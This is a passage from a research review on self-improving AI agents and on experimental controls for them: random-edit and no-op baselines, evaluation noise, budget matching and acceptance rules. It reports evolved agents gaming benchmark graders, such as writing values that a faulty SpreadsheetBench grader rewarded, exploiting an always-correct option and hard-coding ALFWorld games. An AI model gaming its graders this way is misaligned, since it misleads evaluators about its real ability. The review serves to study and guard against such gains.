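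*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) comes closer to Ling and colleagues' loop, with a much larger model. Qwen3.8-27B analyzes its own answers and weights, writes eight candidate edits per generation, and adopts the best one if it improves the score on 500 hidden problems. Over five generations, its score on those problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, and its score on a held-out test rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

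The experiment had no random-edit, no-op or frozen-editor arm, but its reported figures allow a rough estimate of the noise. The original model solved 82.6% of the test problems at least once in four tries, and 76.3% of all tries were right. Together, these figures imply that the score varies between repeat evaluations with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 points. With that much noise, forty edits with no effect on ability would raise the best in-loop score by about 0.7 to 1.2 points, so luck could account for up to half of the 2.5-point rise. The held-out gain of 1.45 points is probably real, since it is about two to three standard deviations of the difference between two evaluations, but random edits might have produced some of it.

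Zhang and Li also conclude that the edited model remains an effective editor. The gains per generation were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.00 points, about what one would expect from an unchanged editor given more tries.

The best evidence that a model can usefully edit its own weights comes from *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3.5-27B could run code on its weights, read its internal activity and test its edits. It submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew its edit in the other five. The best submitted edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, with eight answers per problem. Fan and colleagues had fixed the test in advance. The gain is too large to be noise, and it doesn't depend on the editor improving, because the unedited model made every edit.

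That comparison is with the unedited model, so it doesn't show what random edits would have achieved. The winning edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. The setting also affects how quickly those layers forget, much like the 16 numbers in the smaller model. A sampler that shifted one kind of tensor by the same amount in every layer might well find the same edit. Smaller models in the same study did choose random noise as their edits, and one of them fell from 47.5% to zero. But it had tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so those tests couldn't reveal a loss.

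In another experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with large random numbers, which left the copy unable to solve anything. The model found the damaged matrix and restored the copy to 33.0% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Random edits would be almost useless here, because a sampler would have to hit the right rows among hundreds of matrices. But an informed edit doesn't require a language model. Yao (2026) reports in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* that a fixed diagnostic procedure chose the right kind of repair in 83.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for a 27-billion-parameter model with the same tools.

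### From weights to prompts and code

Ling and colleagues' experimental design applies directly to prompts and code. An experimenter can replace the editor with a random sampler, keep the acceptance rule, measure how much the unedited agent's score varies, and re-test the best random edits before deciding whether any of them work.

The tie on GSM8K carries over much less well to agents that edit their own scaffolds. Random changes mostly break code, so a sampler would waste far more of its budget there. Language models also know much more about prompts and programs than about columns of unlabelled numbers. A model with 0.8 billion parameters, given a few summary statistics and no way to analyse them, is about the weakest informed editor one could choose. A current model editing its own scaffold should have a much larger advantage over chance.

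The kind of failure also matters for scaffold edits. If most of an agent's failures come from answers that hit a length limit or miss the required format, many different edits can fix them, so a random or uninformed editor may look surprisingly good. Counting unfinished and badly formatted answers before starting the loop would show how much of the possible gain comes from fixing them.

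## Evolved scaffolds under repeated scoring and equal compute

Researchers have rarely compared systems that evolve a whole scaffold with a random editor, but they can still test simpler explanations for a gain. They can score the evolved agent again, add one sentence to the original agent instead of the evolved edits, or give the original agent equal compute. Several groups ran such tests in 2026. Many of the gains they examined shrank, some to almost nothing, but others persisted.

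### Evaluation noise and run-to-run variance

Zeng and colleagues ran seven published methods 1,030 times, with six language models on four benchmarks. Some of the methods edit text that the agent reads, such as its prompt or a file of written skills, and others rewrite the scaffold's code. They ran each combination of method, model and benchmark 8 or 16 times independently, and scored each resulting agent on the final test 8 or 16 times.

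Testing one agent repeatedly gives the evaluation noise, whose standard deviation is σ. The run-to-run variance, τ², comes from comparing the agents that different runs of one method produced:

τ² = (variance of the agents' average scores) − σ²/*M*

Here *M* is the number of tests per agent, and the subtraction removes the noise left in each average. The score of a single run tested once has a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²).

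For GEPA with GPT-5.6 Luna on Terminal-Bench, σ was 3.6 points and τ was 6.0, so a single score would have a standard deviation of 7.0 points. Testing the same winner 16 times would cut the scoring noise (σ) to 0.9 points, but the total standard deviation would fall only to 6.1 because retesting would not reduce the run-to-run variation (τ).

Published differences between methods are often smaller than this. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers and found that the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate. If someone ran four text-editing methods once each on Terminal-Bench and tested each method's winner once, the best method would score highest only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. On the other three benchmarks, it would score highest 51% to 73% of the time.

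### A hundred equally good skills

These methods could be failing because the editor produces no useful edits or because the selection rule doesn't pick the useful ones. To test which, Zeng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash study logs from ten Terminal-Bench tasks and write 100 skill files. They then tried every skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks, without any selection.

With a two-hour limit per attempt, the estimated success rate of the best skill for each task, averaged over the ten tasks, rose from 49.2% when one skill was drawn at random to 61.8% when 100 were drawn.

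To see how much of this rise from 49.2% to 61.8% was luck, Zeng and colleagues simulated 1,000 pools for each task in which every skill had the same success rate, then applied the same calculation. The best of 100 equal skills reached 58.4%. The real skills scored 3.4 points higher, or 3.3 under the benchmark's shorter time limits. Nearly three-quarters of the rise therefore came from picking the maximum of noisy estimates.

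This equal-quality null is a simulated version of testing unchanged copies. The lead over it shows that some of the skills were better than others. It doesn't show that the editor understood the failures, because arbitrary edits can also differ in quality, as He's whitespace variants did. The size of the lead also depends on how much the skills are assumed to be able to differ. Under the other assumptions Zeng and colleagues tried, the lead ranged from 2.2 to 6.4 points, and at the lower end it was no longer clearly above zero.

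The calculation also picks the best skill separately for each task. The best single skill averaged 57.5% over all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average skill, but this gap was not compared with what chance would produce. With 160 attempts per skill, the standard deviation of a skill's average score is up to 4 points, so the best of 100 equally good skills could beat the average by as much as 10 points by chance.

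A second pool of 100 skills shows more clearly whether the edits helped, because it also includes the unedited agent. About 30% (±14 points) of those skills were worse than having no skill. Most were probably at least as good as the original, so the editor proposed useful changes.

### Choosing the better of two skills

Zeng and colleagues used the second pool to test how often selection picks the better of two skills. The choice was based on one attempt with each skill, and the remaining attempts determined which skill was better. Choosing by score was right 49.7% of the time, about chance. GEPA's own rule, which used two attempts per skill, was right 48.6% of the time, and language models given the full log of an attempt were right 45% to 49% of the time.

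This test is harder than selection in a normal loop because it compares skills on one task at a time. Each score is a single pass or fail, so many pairs must tie. A normal loop adds up results over many tasks (18 in the Terminal-Bench runs) and should do somewhat better.

When Zeng and colleagues re-scored the agents from complete runs, almost none of the in-loop gain remained. The re-scoring used the same 18 tasks as the selection, so a change of tasks can't explain the loss. The runs all started from the same agent, but by the last round the agents' true quality had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points across runs.

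The best evidence that noise was limiting the loop is that results improved when Zeng and colleagues reduced it. They ran SkillOpt-Lite, a method that edits a skill file, and scored each candidate by its average over 16 tests instead of by a single test. Over 16 runs, the average final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single tests, a mediocre candidate sometimes got a lucky score that no later candidate could beat, and the search stalled within four rounds.

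Both versions used the same type of editor, so the gain should come from better selection. However, Zeng and colleagues don't give an interval for the 3-point difference, and testing each candidate 16 times takes a lot of compute.

### One sentence in place of an evolved prompt

Some evolved agents improve by 30 points or more, which is too much for noise to explain. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on twelve benchmarks with three models. They read the evolved instructions, picked the one that seemed most responsible for each gain, wrote it as a short rule and added only that rule to the original agent. In the 27 combinations of model and benchmark where the evolved agent gained more than 3 points, the rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

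They also repaired the graders where a shortcut could earn points and scored the same agents again. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4 nano.

| Benchmark | Original agent | Evolved agent | Original plus one rule | Evolved agent's gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 33.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% | 6.7 points |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 32.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 1.8 points |
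| HotpotQA (questions across several texts) | 40.2% | 63.6% | 58.4% | 5.8 points |
| LiveMathematicianBench (recent theorems) | 29.0% | 56.1% | 28.3% | −1.7 points |
| HoVer (fact-checking) | 50.3% | 58.2% | 53.7% | no shortcut found |

On SpreadsheetBench, the grader didn't recalculate formulas, so it treated every cell with a formula as empty. The rule was to write computed values instead. On AIME, the grader accepted only a bare integer. Across all the repaired benchmarks, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

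Some multiple-choice questions in LiveMathematicianBench include an option saying that one of the other options is correct but a stronger result can be proved. Whenever this option appears, it is the right answer. The one-sentence rule failed here because the model mostly didn't follow it, choosing the option on only 4% of those questions. The evolved skill file explained the advice and repeated it, which raised the rate to 67%. On questions without the option, the evolved file didn't help.

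Zeng and colleagues wrote each rule for the one-sentence control after reading what evolution had found. The control shows that one simple change can produce most of the gain, but not that anyone would have found that change without a search. Exploiting a grader may also require an editor that reads the feedback closely. These results are therefore better evidence about whether the gains are useful than about whether the edits were informed.

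Several gains were real. On HotpotQA, improvements of 5.5 to 7.6 points survived the repair, and the agents retrieved more of the articles they needed. On HoVer, evolution gained 8 to 13 points through better retrieval, and one sentence recovered less than half of that gain for two of the three models. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, two methods that edit code improved two models by 16 to 32 points. The original agent could see only the last two steps of its history, and a run that changed only this setting gained 29 points.

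SpreadsheetBench also shows that whether selection can find an effect depends on the effect's size. With the faulty grader, writing values instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 points, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano ended up doing this. With the repaired grader, it still raised scores by about 6 points, because the grader's software couldn't evaluate some formulas. That is only two or three of the 39 validation tasks, and when Zeng and colleagues reran evolution with the repaired grader, only 2 of 12 agents ended up writing values.

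### Accepted edits that never ran

A selection rule can also accept an edit that does nothing. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) evolved scaffolds for two small Qwen models that planned trips. In each round, a larger model proposed two edits, and the loop tested each one four times on 48 tasks. One accepted edit switched on a self-check whose prompt file didn't exist. In another experiment on web navigation, three accepted edits never ran.

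The acceptance rule makes this likely because it rejects an edit only if the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.02. Scores on a single test have a standard deviation of 0.023, so the difference between two averages of four has a standard deviation of 0.016. An edit with no effect would therefore pass this rule about 89% of the time. Other rules, such as a limit on repeated tool calls, would reject some of these edits. In the longer experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model, 18 of 26 edits (69%) passed all the rules, so passing them is little evidence that an edit helped.

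Tian and colleagues now require evidence that an edit's code ran at least once during the test. This is easy to check, though it doesn't rule out code that runs without making any difference.

The experiment with the 9-billion-parameter model included an accidental control. In each of the first three rounds, one of the two proposals was a new tool that the agent never called. Tian and colleagues rejected these tools for that reason but recorded the scores.

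| Round | Current agent | With an unused tool | With the edit they kept | Kept edit, scored again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.380 | 0.377 |
| 2 | 0.377 | 0.399 | 0.379 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 0.366 | 0.378 | 0.374 | 0.390 |

The unused tools seemed to improve the agent every time, by 0.012 to 0.030, and in two rounds they scored higher than the edit that Tian and colleagues kept. Only the first round's edit differed clearly from them. The unused tools may not be pure no-ops, because a tool's description can affect a model even if the model never calls the tool.

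The last column comes from a rule that Tian and colleagues added after an earlier failure. Every time the loop accepts an edit, it scores the new agent again and uses that score as the standard for the next round. In the earlier experiment, one lucky evaluation had set the standard too high, and the loop then rejected eight edits in a row. The correction can be large. In three late rounds with the smaller model, rescoring lowered the scores of accepted edits from 0.316 to 0.282, from 0.327 to 0.288 and from 0.323 to 0.305.

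The agents still improved with these precautions. On 72 held-out tasks, the smaller model's score rose from 0.164 to 0.297 and the larger one's from 0.323 to 0.442. Both gains are well above Tian and colleagues' noise threshold of 0.035, or 0.05 where they had only two tests. The smaller model improved mainly by finishing more often, delivering a usable plan on 90% of held-out tasks instead of 55%. As with the edits to Qwen's weights, many different changes might fix a failure to finish. Tian and colleagues didn't try random edits or give the original agent extra attempts, so it isn't clear how much the choice of edits contributed.

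### Dividing a gain into three parts

Ding and colleagues developed a way to split a gain by its source, which they call Harness-Delta Attribution. It takes four scores on the tasks used during evolution:

- *S*(original), the score of the original scaffold.
- *S*(scaled), the score of the original scaffold with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses.
- *S*(neutral), the score of the evolved scaffold with any detected shortcuts disabled.
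- *S*(evolved), the score of the evolved scaffold as it is.

An AI agent proposes how to match the computation and which parts count as shortcuts, and a person checks both decisions. The three parts of the gain are then

extra compute = *S*(scaled) − *S*(original)

overfitting = *S*(evolved) − *S*(neutral)

remainder = *S*(neutral) − *S*(scaled)

and they add up to *S*(evolved) − *S*(original).

Evolving the scaffold raised Qwen3-4B's score on 48 SWE-bench tasks by 27.1 percentage points, or 13 tasks. The evolved scaffold made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original. To match this, Ding and colleagues gave the original three attempts per task instead of two and counted a task as solved if any attempt worked. That added 3 tasks, so extra compute accounts for about 23% of the gain.

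Another rule warned the agent when its patch added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8. Evolution had fitted these limits to the 48 tasks, most of which needed only small fixes, and the rule could discourage a correct larger patch elsewhere. Disabling it lost 3 tasks, another 23%. The remaining 7 tasks, or 54%, come from changes such as notifying the agent when an edit command hasn't changed any file, which should help with nearly any coding task.

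Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method, and found a statistically significant gain in 21. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra compute for 14%, which leaves 32%. The averages differ so much between benchmarks that the overall figures depend mostly on the choice of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
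|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (finding many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

On LiveMathematicianBench, all three evolution methods found the option that is always correct. On CREATE, which rewards a large pool of different answers, one evolved scaffold made 20 model calls per question. For another model, the original scaffold did better than the evolved one when given equal compute.

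The ALFWorld results show why a held-out test can miss overfitting. For a model with 0.8 billion parameters, evolution produced a 503-line program that looks up where objects usually are and never calls the model. It won every game used during evolution, and it also won 93.3% of the held-out games because they use the same simulator. Whether this is overfitting depends on what the benchmark is for. The program plays ALFWorld very well, but its score doesn't measure how well the model can plan.

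The large remainder on SWE-bench is the most encouraging result, but a large remainder doesn't guarantee a real improvement. In two of the five cases, the method attributed all of a small gain (4 tasks out of 48 in one case, 6 in the other) to the remainder, yet the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

One reason may be that the formula has no term for luck. Evolution returns the scaffold with the highest score on the search tasks, so luck probably inflates that score somewhat. If Ding and colleagues find no shortcuts and no extra compute, the formula counts all of this inflation in the remainder. If they disable a shortcut and run the scaffold again, some of the inflation disappears along with the shortcut and is counted as overfitting. Scoring the evolved scaffold again before splitting the gain would remove most of this problem.

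### Equal compute with the search included

Ding and colleagues match the computation that the finished agents use on a task. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang and colleagues also include the computation used in the search. They gave every method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench. Evolution used its attempts to test and revise one scaffold over five rounds, while the baselines used theirs to solve the tasks with the original scaffold.

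The table shows averages across three models. In the middle column, no method received pass/fail results from the benchmark's tests. In the last column, every method did, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without test results | Any of five attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | |
| Original scaffold, five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
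| Original scaffold, each attempt revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold evolved over five rounds | 67.4% | 79.0% |

Evolution came last in both columns among the methods with five attempts. Wang and colleagues also compare the 82.0% with the 69.7% from a single attempt with the best evolved scaffold. The 79.0% is a fairer comparison, because the 82.0% comes from five attempts.

Counting the compute used in the search also puts evolution at a disadvantage because an evolved scaffold can be reused. That compute could be spread over thousands of later tasks, while repeated attempts use five times as much compute on every task. But reuse only helps if the scaffold improves results on new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved a scaffold on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after evolution,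 though a test this small could miss an improvement of a few points.

Evolution did much better in long games, where the agent edited its own scaffold while playing. In ARC-AGI-3, agents play games with unexplained rules and are scored on how efficiently they play compared with people. Each version of the agent had 2,000 actions. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score was 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when the agent could edit its notes, skills and tools. The self-editing version did better in 19 of the 25 games and worse in 4. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the average rose from 21.1 to 38.2.

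Part of the gain came from keeping notes, which the fixed version couldn't do. Notes alone raised Opus's score to 59.3, and editing skills and tools added the rest. On five strategy and simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, self-editing raised the average score by 13.3% with Opus and by 8.5% with GPT-5.4 over the same 12 hours of play.

The budgets were equal, so more attempts can't explain these gains. Wang and colleagues didn't test random edits, but a random editor would be very unlikely to write the tools that helped, such as one that compares successive frames of a game. The edits also only had to help with the game in progress, so it didn't matter if they failed to transfer to other tasks.

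### A second round and a different order

A scaffold that has improved once may not keep improving. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) gave three methods 200 test runs each to improve a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks. They then added ten new tasks and gave each method another 200 runs. Every agent tried every task twice.

The authors work at RELAI, and their method, RELAI-VCL, had the highest score at every stage. It rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. After the second round, it succeeded on 77.3% of attempts, compared with 56.8% for the original agent. They also report that GEPA's agent scored 54.5%, below the original, when the ten new tasks were added.

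These percentages come from very few attempts. GEPA's apparent loss is a difference of one success in 44 attempts, 24 against 25. The cleanest comparison is on the ten new tasks before any method had trained on them, with 20 attempts per agent. The published percentages imply 10 successes for the original agent, 7 for GEPA, 13 for RELAI-VCL and 14 for Meta-Harness. Meta-Harness, which edits scaffold code, did slightly better on these unseen tasks than RELAI-VCL, which led overall. With one run per method and no random or unchanged arm, the experiment can't show which method is best, or that rejecting edits that break old tasks caused the improvement.

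Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two methods in which a web-browsing agent writes notes after each task and reads them during later ones. Neither method has a selection rule that tests whether the notes help. They repeated their experiments three times. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, the better method, ReasoningBank, scored 1.5 points above the same agent without notes, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23).

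That small gain also depended on the order of the tasks. The usual order starts with easy tasks, on which the agent without notes succeeds about 75% of the time, and moves to harder ones. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points below the agent without notes. Adding notes also increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but an increase is plausible because a bad note written early can affect every later task.

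Some of the notes were clearly wrong for the setting, such as advice to use a website's API when the agent could only use a browser. Ye and colleagues gave the model that writes the notes a clearer description of the environment, feedback from it and the grading criteria for each task. This recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling, so the agent would still have done better without its notes.

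## How to run a fair random-edit and no-op comparison

Almost nobody has tested a random editor in the same loop as an agent that edits its own scaffold. The protocol below combines controls from the earlier experiments with a method from artificial life, the study of simulated evolving populations.

1. Choose one starting agent and three separate sets of tasks, one to draw failures from, one for selection and one for the final test.
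2. Decide what the editor may change. The scorer, the test data and the record of the budget should stay out of its reach, in what Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, call a protected verification layer. The answer format belongs there too. When He put the format rules out of the editor's reach, Qwen's edits broke 5% to 7% of right answers, instead of the 31% seen with clean instructions in the first study, though the studies also differed in other ways.
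3. Write down the arms, the distribution of random edits, the acceptance rule and the planned comparisons before running anything. He published a dated hash (a digital fingerprint) of each version of his plan, which documents when he changed it.
4. Run every arm as a complete loop, several times, from the same starting agent.
5. Give each run's winner the same final tasks, the same number of fresh evaluations and the same computation per task.

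### Crossing edits with selection

An experimenter can weaken the editor and the selection rule separately. The full design therefore runs each kind of edit twice, once keeping children by score and once keeping them by lottery. These fresh scores are invented:

| Edits | Kept by score | Kept by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | 50 | 50 |
| Random | 51 | 42 |
| Written by a model without feedback | 54 | 49 |
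| Written by a model with feedback | 57 | 53 |

With selection on score, random edits end up 1 point above no-ops, and this difference is the real gain from selecting among arbitrary changes.

The model without feedback scores 3 points more than the random editor. Its edits draw on prior knowledge of what a good scaffold looks like, and they also produce code that runs. If both editors made the same number of proposals, some of the 3 points may come from the model's run having more working children to choose from.

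Feedback adds another 3 points, but the gain may not come from diagnosing failures, because the model can also learn from a log what the tasks look like and which answers the scorer accepts. Another arm, with feedback from unrelated failures, would help separate these effects. If that arm scored 56, only 1 of the 3 points would depend on seeing the agent's relevant failures.

A paper that compared only the first and last agents would report a gain of 7 points, but 4 of those points needed no information about the agent's failures.

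The lottery column shows the effect of the edits without selection. Random edits lower the score from 50 to 42, and selecting on score adds 9 points. Selection adds only 4 points for the model with feedback, whose edits helped on average even without it. The gap between the two editors is 11 points under the lottery and 6 under selection on score. Because selection offsets much of the harm from random edits, comparing only selected agents would understate the difference in edit quality.

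The two no-op cells contain the same agent, so re-scoring the starting agent many times fills both.

### Random selection and neutral shadows

The random-selection baseline has to keep as many edits as the scoring rule does. If the scoring rule keeps 10 of 80 edits and the baseline keeps 40, the baseline's final agent has four times as many edits, and harmful ones accumulate. One solution is to run the loops in pairs. Whenever the scored run keeps an edited agent, its partner also keeps one, picked at random.

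Artificial-life researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, because a genotype that lasted a long time in a simulated population could be well adapted or just lucky. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied Echo, a simulation in which creatures fight, trade and mate. They paired each run with a "neutral shadow", a second population in which a random member reproduced every time a creature was born in Echo. The timing of deaths and the mutation rate also matched Echo's, but genotypes in the shadow could last only by luck.

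Rechtsteiner and Bedau (1999), in *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity*, did the same for a simulation of foraging bugs. They took the difference between a run and its shadow as the effect of natural selection, and found that genotypes lasted significantly longer in the real runs. A shadow can also help replace an arbitrary cut-off with a measured one. Some studies of Ecolab, a simulated ecology, had counted a species as successful once it had more than 10 individuals. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, the real and shadow populations looked nearly the same up to 50 individuals, so probably only populations above 50 reflect adaptation.

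Neutral shadows correspond to the lottery column of the table, because they keep the variation and make selection random. A random-edit baseline randomizes the edits instead and leaves selection in place. A neutral shadow of an agent loop could show that selection mattered, but not that the editor chose its edits well.

Shadow creatures are also easier to breed than agents. They are only labels with a genotype, so any of them can reproduce at any time, whereas an edit written for one agent may not work on another. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) describes a version better suited to agents. Its "lockstep" runs force a birth or death whenever one happened in the original run, but choose at random which creatures reproduce or die. For agents, the experimenter would call the editor on a randomly chosen parent, repeat until a child works, and count the extra calls.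 An editor with feedback would still receive test results in such a run, so scores would no longer affect selection but could still affect the edits.

Rechtsteiner and Bedau point out that every new system needs its own shadow and that results from different shadows are hard to compare. They therefore built a generic model with a few settings, such as population size and mutation rate, and it behaved much like the tailor-made shadows. The simulation of the Darwin Gödel Machine by He serves as a similar generic model for random edits, since it needs little more than the share of edits that work, the spread of their effects and the evaluation noise.

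### Building random edits that run

A random editor has to get changes that run from somewhere, and every source brings some knowledge with it.

| Method | What chance decides | Knowledge left in |
|---|---|---|
| Switch components from a library on or off | Which components the agent has | The judgement of whoever compiled the library |
| Delete or swap parts of the scaffold | Which parts change | The design of the starting agent, and the experimenter's division of it into parts |
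| Transplant edits written for other failures | Which edit the agent gets | The model's general knowledge and coding skill, and whatever the failures have in common |
| Ask a model for a change without showing it any evidence | Only the model's sampling | All of the model's general knowledge, and anything it can infer from the code |

If random edits are drawn from a library of twenty tools known to help coding agents, almost any draw will look good, just as hand-designed search spaces made random search look good in neural architecture search. Random deletions and swaps use the least prior knowledge, but they can't add a tool that the agent lacks. An informed editor could then beat the random one because it can make more kinds of change, even if it chooses among them badly. Ling and colleagues' weight sampler had a similar limit because its range excluded the shift that produced the best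 self-edited model.

Transplants are probably the best match for an agent's own edits. They have the same style and similar size, and most should still run if the parents are alike. They should come from everything the editor proposed, because accepted edits have already been through selection. They should also come from failures of a different kind. In He's shop agent, a failure from the same family of tasks was as useful to the editor as the target failure, so transplants within a family would hardly be random.

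Asking a model for a change without showing it any evidence is the blind-model arm in the first table, and calling that change random would be misleading. A compromise is to choose the location and type of change at random, for instance "add a check to the file editor", and have a model write the code. The model then no longer chooses what to change, but it still uses its coding skill.

Whatever the method, a report should give the viability of the random edits, their average effect and the spread of their effects. The spread strongly affects the real gain. In the earlier example with 20 children and evaluation noise of 5 points, random edits with a spread of 3 points produced a real gain of about 3 points. With a spread of 1 point the gain would be 0.4, and with a spread of 6 it would be 8.6. A random editor that makes only tiny changes is close to a no-op, so beating it shows little.

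### Matching the budgets

Two editors can have equal numbers of proposals, working edits, evaluations or tokens, but rarely all four. Suppose a model and a random editor write working edits of exactly the same quality, with an average effect of zero and a spread of 3 points. Half of the model's proposals work, compared with a tenth of the random ones. A model proposal costs a million tokens to write, as does each evaluation. Random proposals are free, and a start-up check rejects broken agents at no cost. If each editor edits a 50% agent once per proposal, and the best child wins, the expected fresh scores are:

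| What is equal | Model's working edits | Random working edits | Model | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 proposals | 50 | 10 | 53.5 | 52.4 |
| 50 working edits | 50 | 50 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| 150 million tokens | 50 | 150 | 53.5 | 54.1 |

Whether the model wins, ties or loses depends only on the budget rule. Matching on evaluations gives the same result here as matching on working edits, because only working children are tested. The two would differ if some children got more tests than others, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

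Matching the editor and the baseline on the number of working edits is the best way to test whether the editor chooses good edits, because selection then has the same number of edits to choose from on both sides. Matching on tokens is better for deciding which method to use, provided the count includes the tokens used for evaluations. Matching on the number of proposals also rewards the editor for writing code that runs, which is a separate skill from knowing what to change.

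Ling and colleagues' experiment matched on valid edits, so the model's many invalid proposals didn't count toward its budget. The MATH-500 result also depended on the size of the budget. An experimenter who logs every proposal can plot fresh scores against several budgets and show whether the ranking changes.

The arms also need the same information. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, choosing among five attempts by test results scored about ten points higher than choosing by the model's own judgement. If only one arm can use the test results, it could gain that much without making better edits.

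### How many runs each arm needs

Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the number of independent runs per arm:

*N* ≥ 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²(τ² + σ²) / Δ²

Δ is the true difference to detect. As before, τ is the standard deviation between runs of one method and σ is the evaluation noise. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

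Take the median published lead of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, a single run tested once has a typical standard deviation of 4.1 points, so τ² + σ² is 4.1² and

*N* ≥ 2 × 2.8² × 4.1² / 3.4² = 22.8,

or 23 runs per arm. The same lead takes about 5 runs on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury documents) and 19 on ALFWorld. A difference of 1.2 points, the lower quartile of published leads, would take 181 runs on Terminal-Bench.

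In the invented example, 23 runs per arm would detect each 3-point difference about 70% of the time. They would detect the 1-point difference between random edits and no-ops only 13% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take 264 runs per arm. The no-op arm has no run-to-run variance, so if it is re-scored enough times to measure its score precisely, 132 runs of the random arm are enough. Testing whether selection helps one editor more than another involves four cells instead of two, so detecting a difference of the same size takes twice as many runs per cell.

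Testing each winner several times often takes fewer task attempts than adding runs. With *M* tests per winner, σ² in the formula becomes σ²/*M*. Suppose τ is 1.5 and σ is 3.8, which together give the 4.1 points above. Zeng and colleagues allowed GEPA up to 128 task attempts per search on Terminal-Bench, and one pass through the final test takes 53. With one test per winner, 23 runs take 4,163 attempts per arm. With four tests per winner, the formula gives 8 runs, which take 2,720 attempts per arm. The normal approximation slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when there are so few, so nine or ten would be safer.

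### PACE and the error rate of acceptance

The usual rule of keeping any child with a higher score lets through a lot of noise. ZayxShawn's alternative, PACE, tests parent and child on the same tasks and ignores the tasks where both succeed or both fail. It then bets on the remaining tasks, much as He's e-value test does:

1. Start with $1.
2. If the child solves a task that the parent failed, multiply the money by 1.5. If the parent solves one that the child failed, halve it.
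3. Accept the child as soon as the money reaches $20.
4. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

Eight straight wins are enough to accept a child. With one loss it takes ten wins.

If the child is no better than the parent, each of these tasks is at least as likely to be a loss as a win. As in He's test, the money then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. For a different error rate α, the threshold is 1/α.

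This guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so a loop that tests 80 worthless edits could still accept four of them on average. The guarantee also assumes that the tasks are a fair test of the new child. This assumption may fail when the loop reuses the same 40 questions, because earlier choices already depended on them. ZayxShawn checks the effect of this reuse only by experiment.

In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the editor could remove. Over five runs with each of two Qwen2.5 models, the usual rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of those edits didn't improve results on a separate set of questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. A paired test with a fixed number of questions did equally well, so the betting wasn't essential there. When the planted instruction did less damage,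 the usual rule gained 18 points, compared with 14 for PACE.

PACE can miss smaller improvements completely. A child that wins 6 of every 10 deciding tasks is clearly better than its parent, but because PACE bets half the money on each one, every ten tasks multiply the money by 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴, or 0.71. The bet loses money in the long run unless the child wins more than 63% of the time. Betting a fifth of the money each time would fix this, but reaching $20 would then typically take about 150 deciding tasks. With half bets, a typical edit in the main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, with about 7 wins and 6 losses, would raise the money to only $17 even if all the wins came first.

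The choice of acceptance rule can change the comparison between editors. Random edits tend to have small effects, so PACE would reject most of them, and the random arm would often return the starting agent. An editor that makes a few large improvements would then look much better against the random arm than it would under a looser rule. Running the main arms under both rules would show how much the choice of rule matters.

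Wu and colleagues keep the chance of accepting any worthless edit during a whole run to at most a chosen rate, say 5%, by dividing that rate among all the tests. One of their schedules gives test number *k* a share of 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)], so the first three tests get a half, a sixth and a twelfth of the total. They also collect new observations once each candidate is final, so that they don't test it on reused results.

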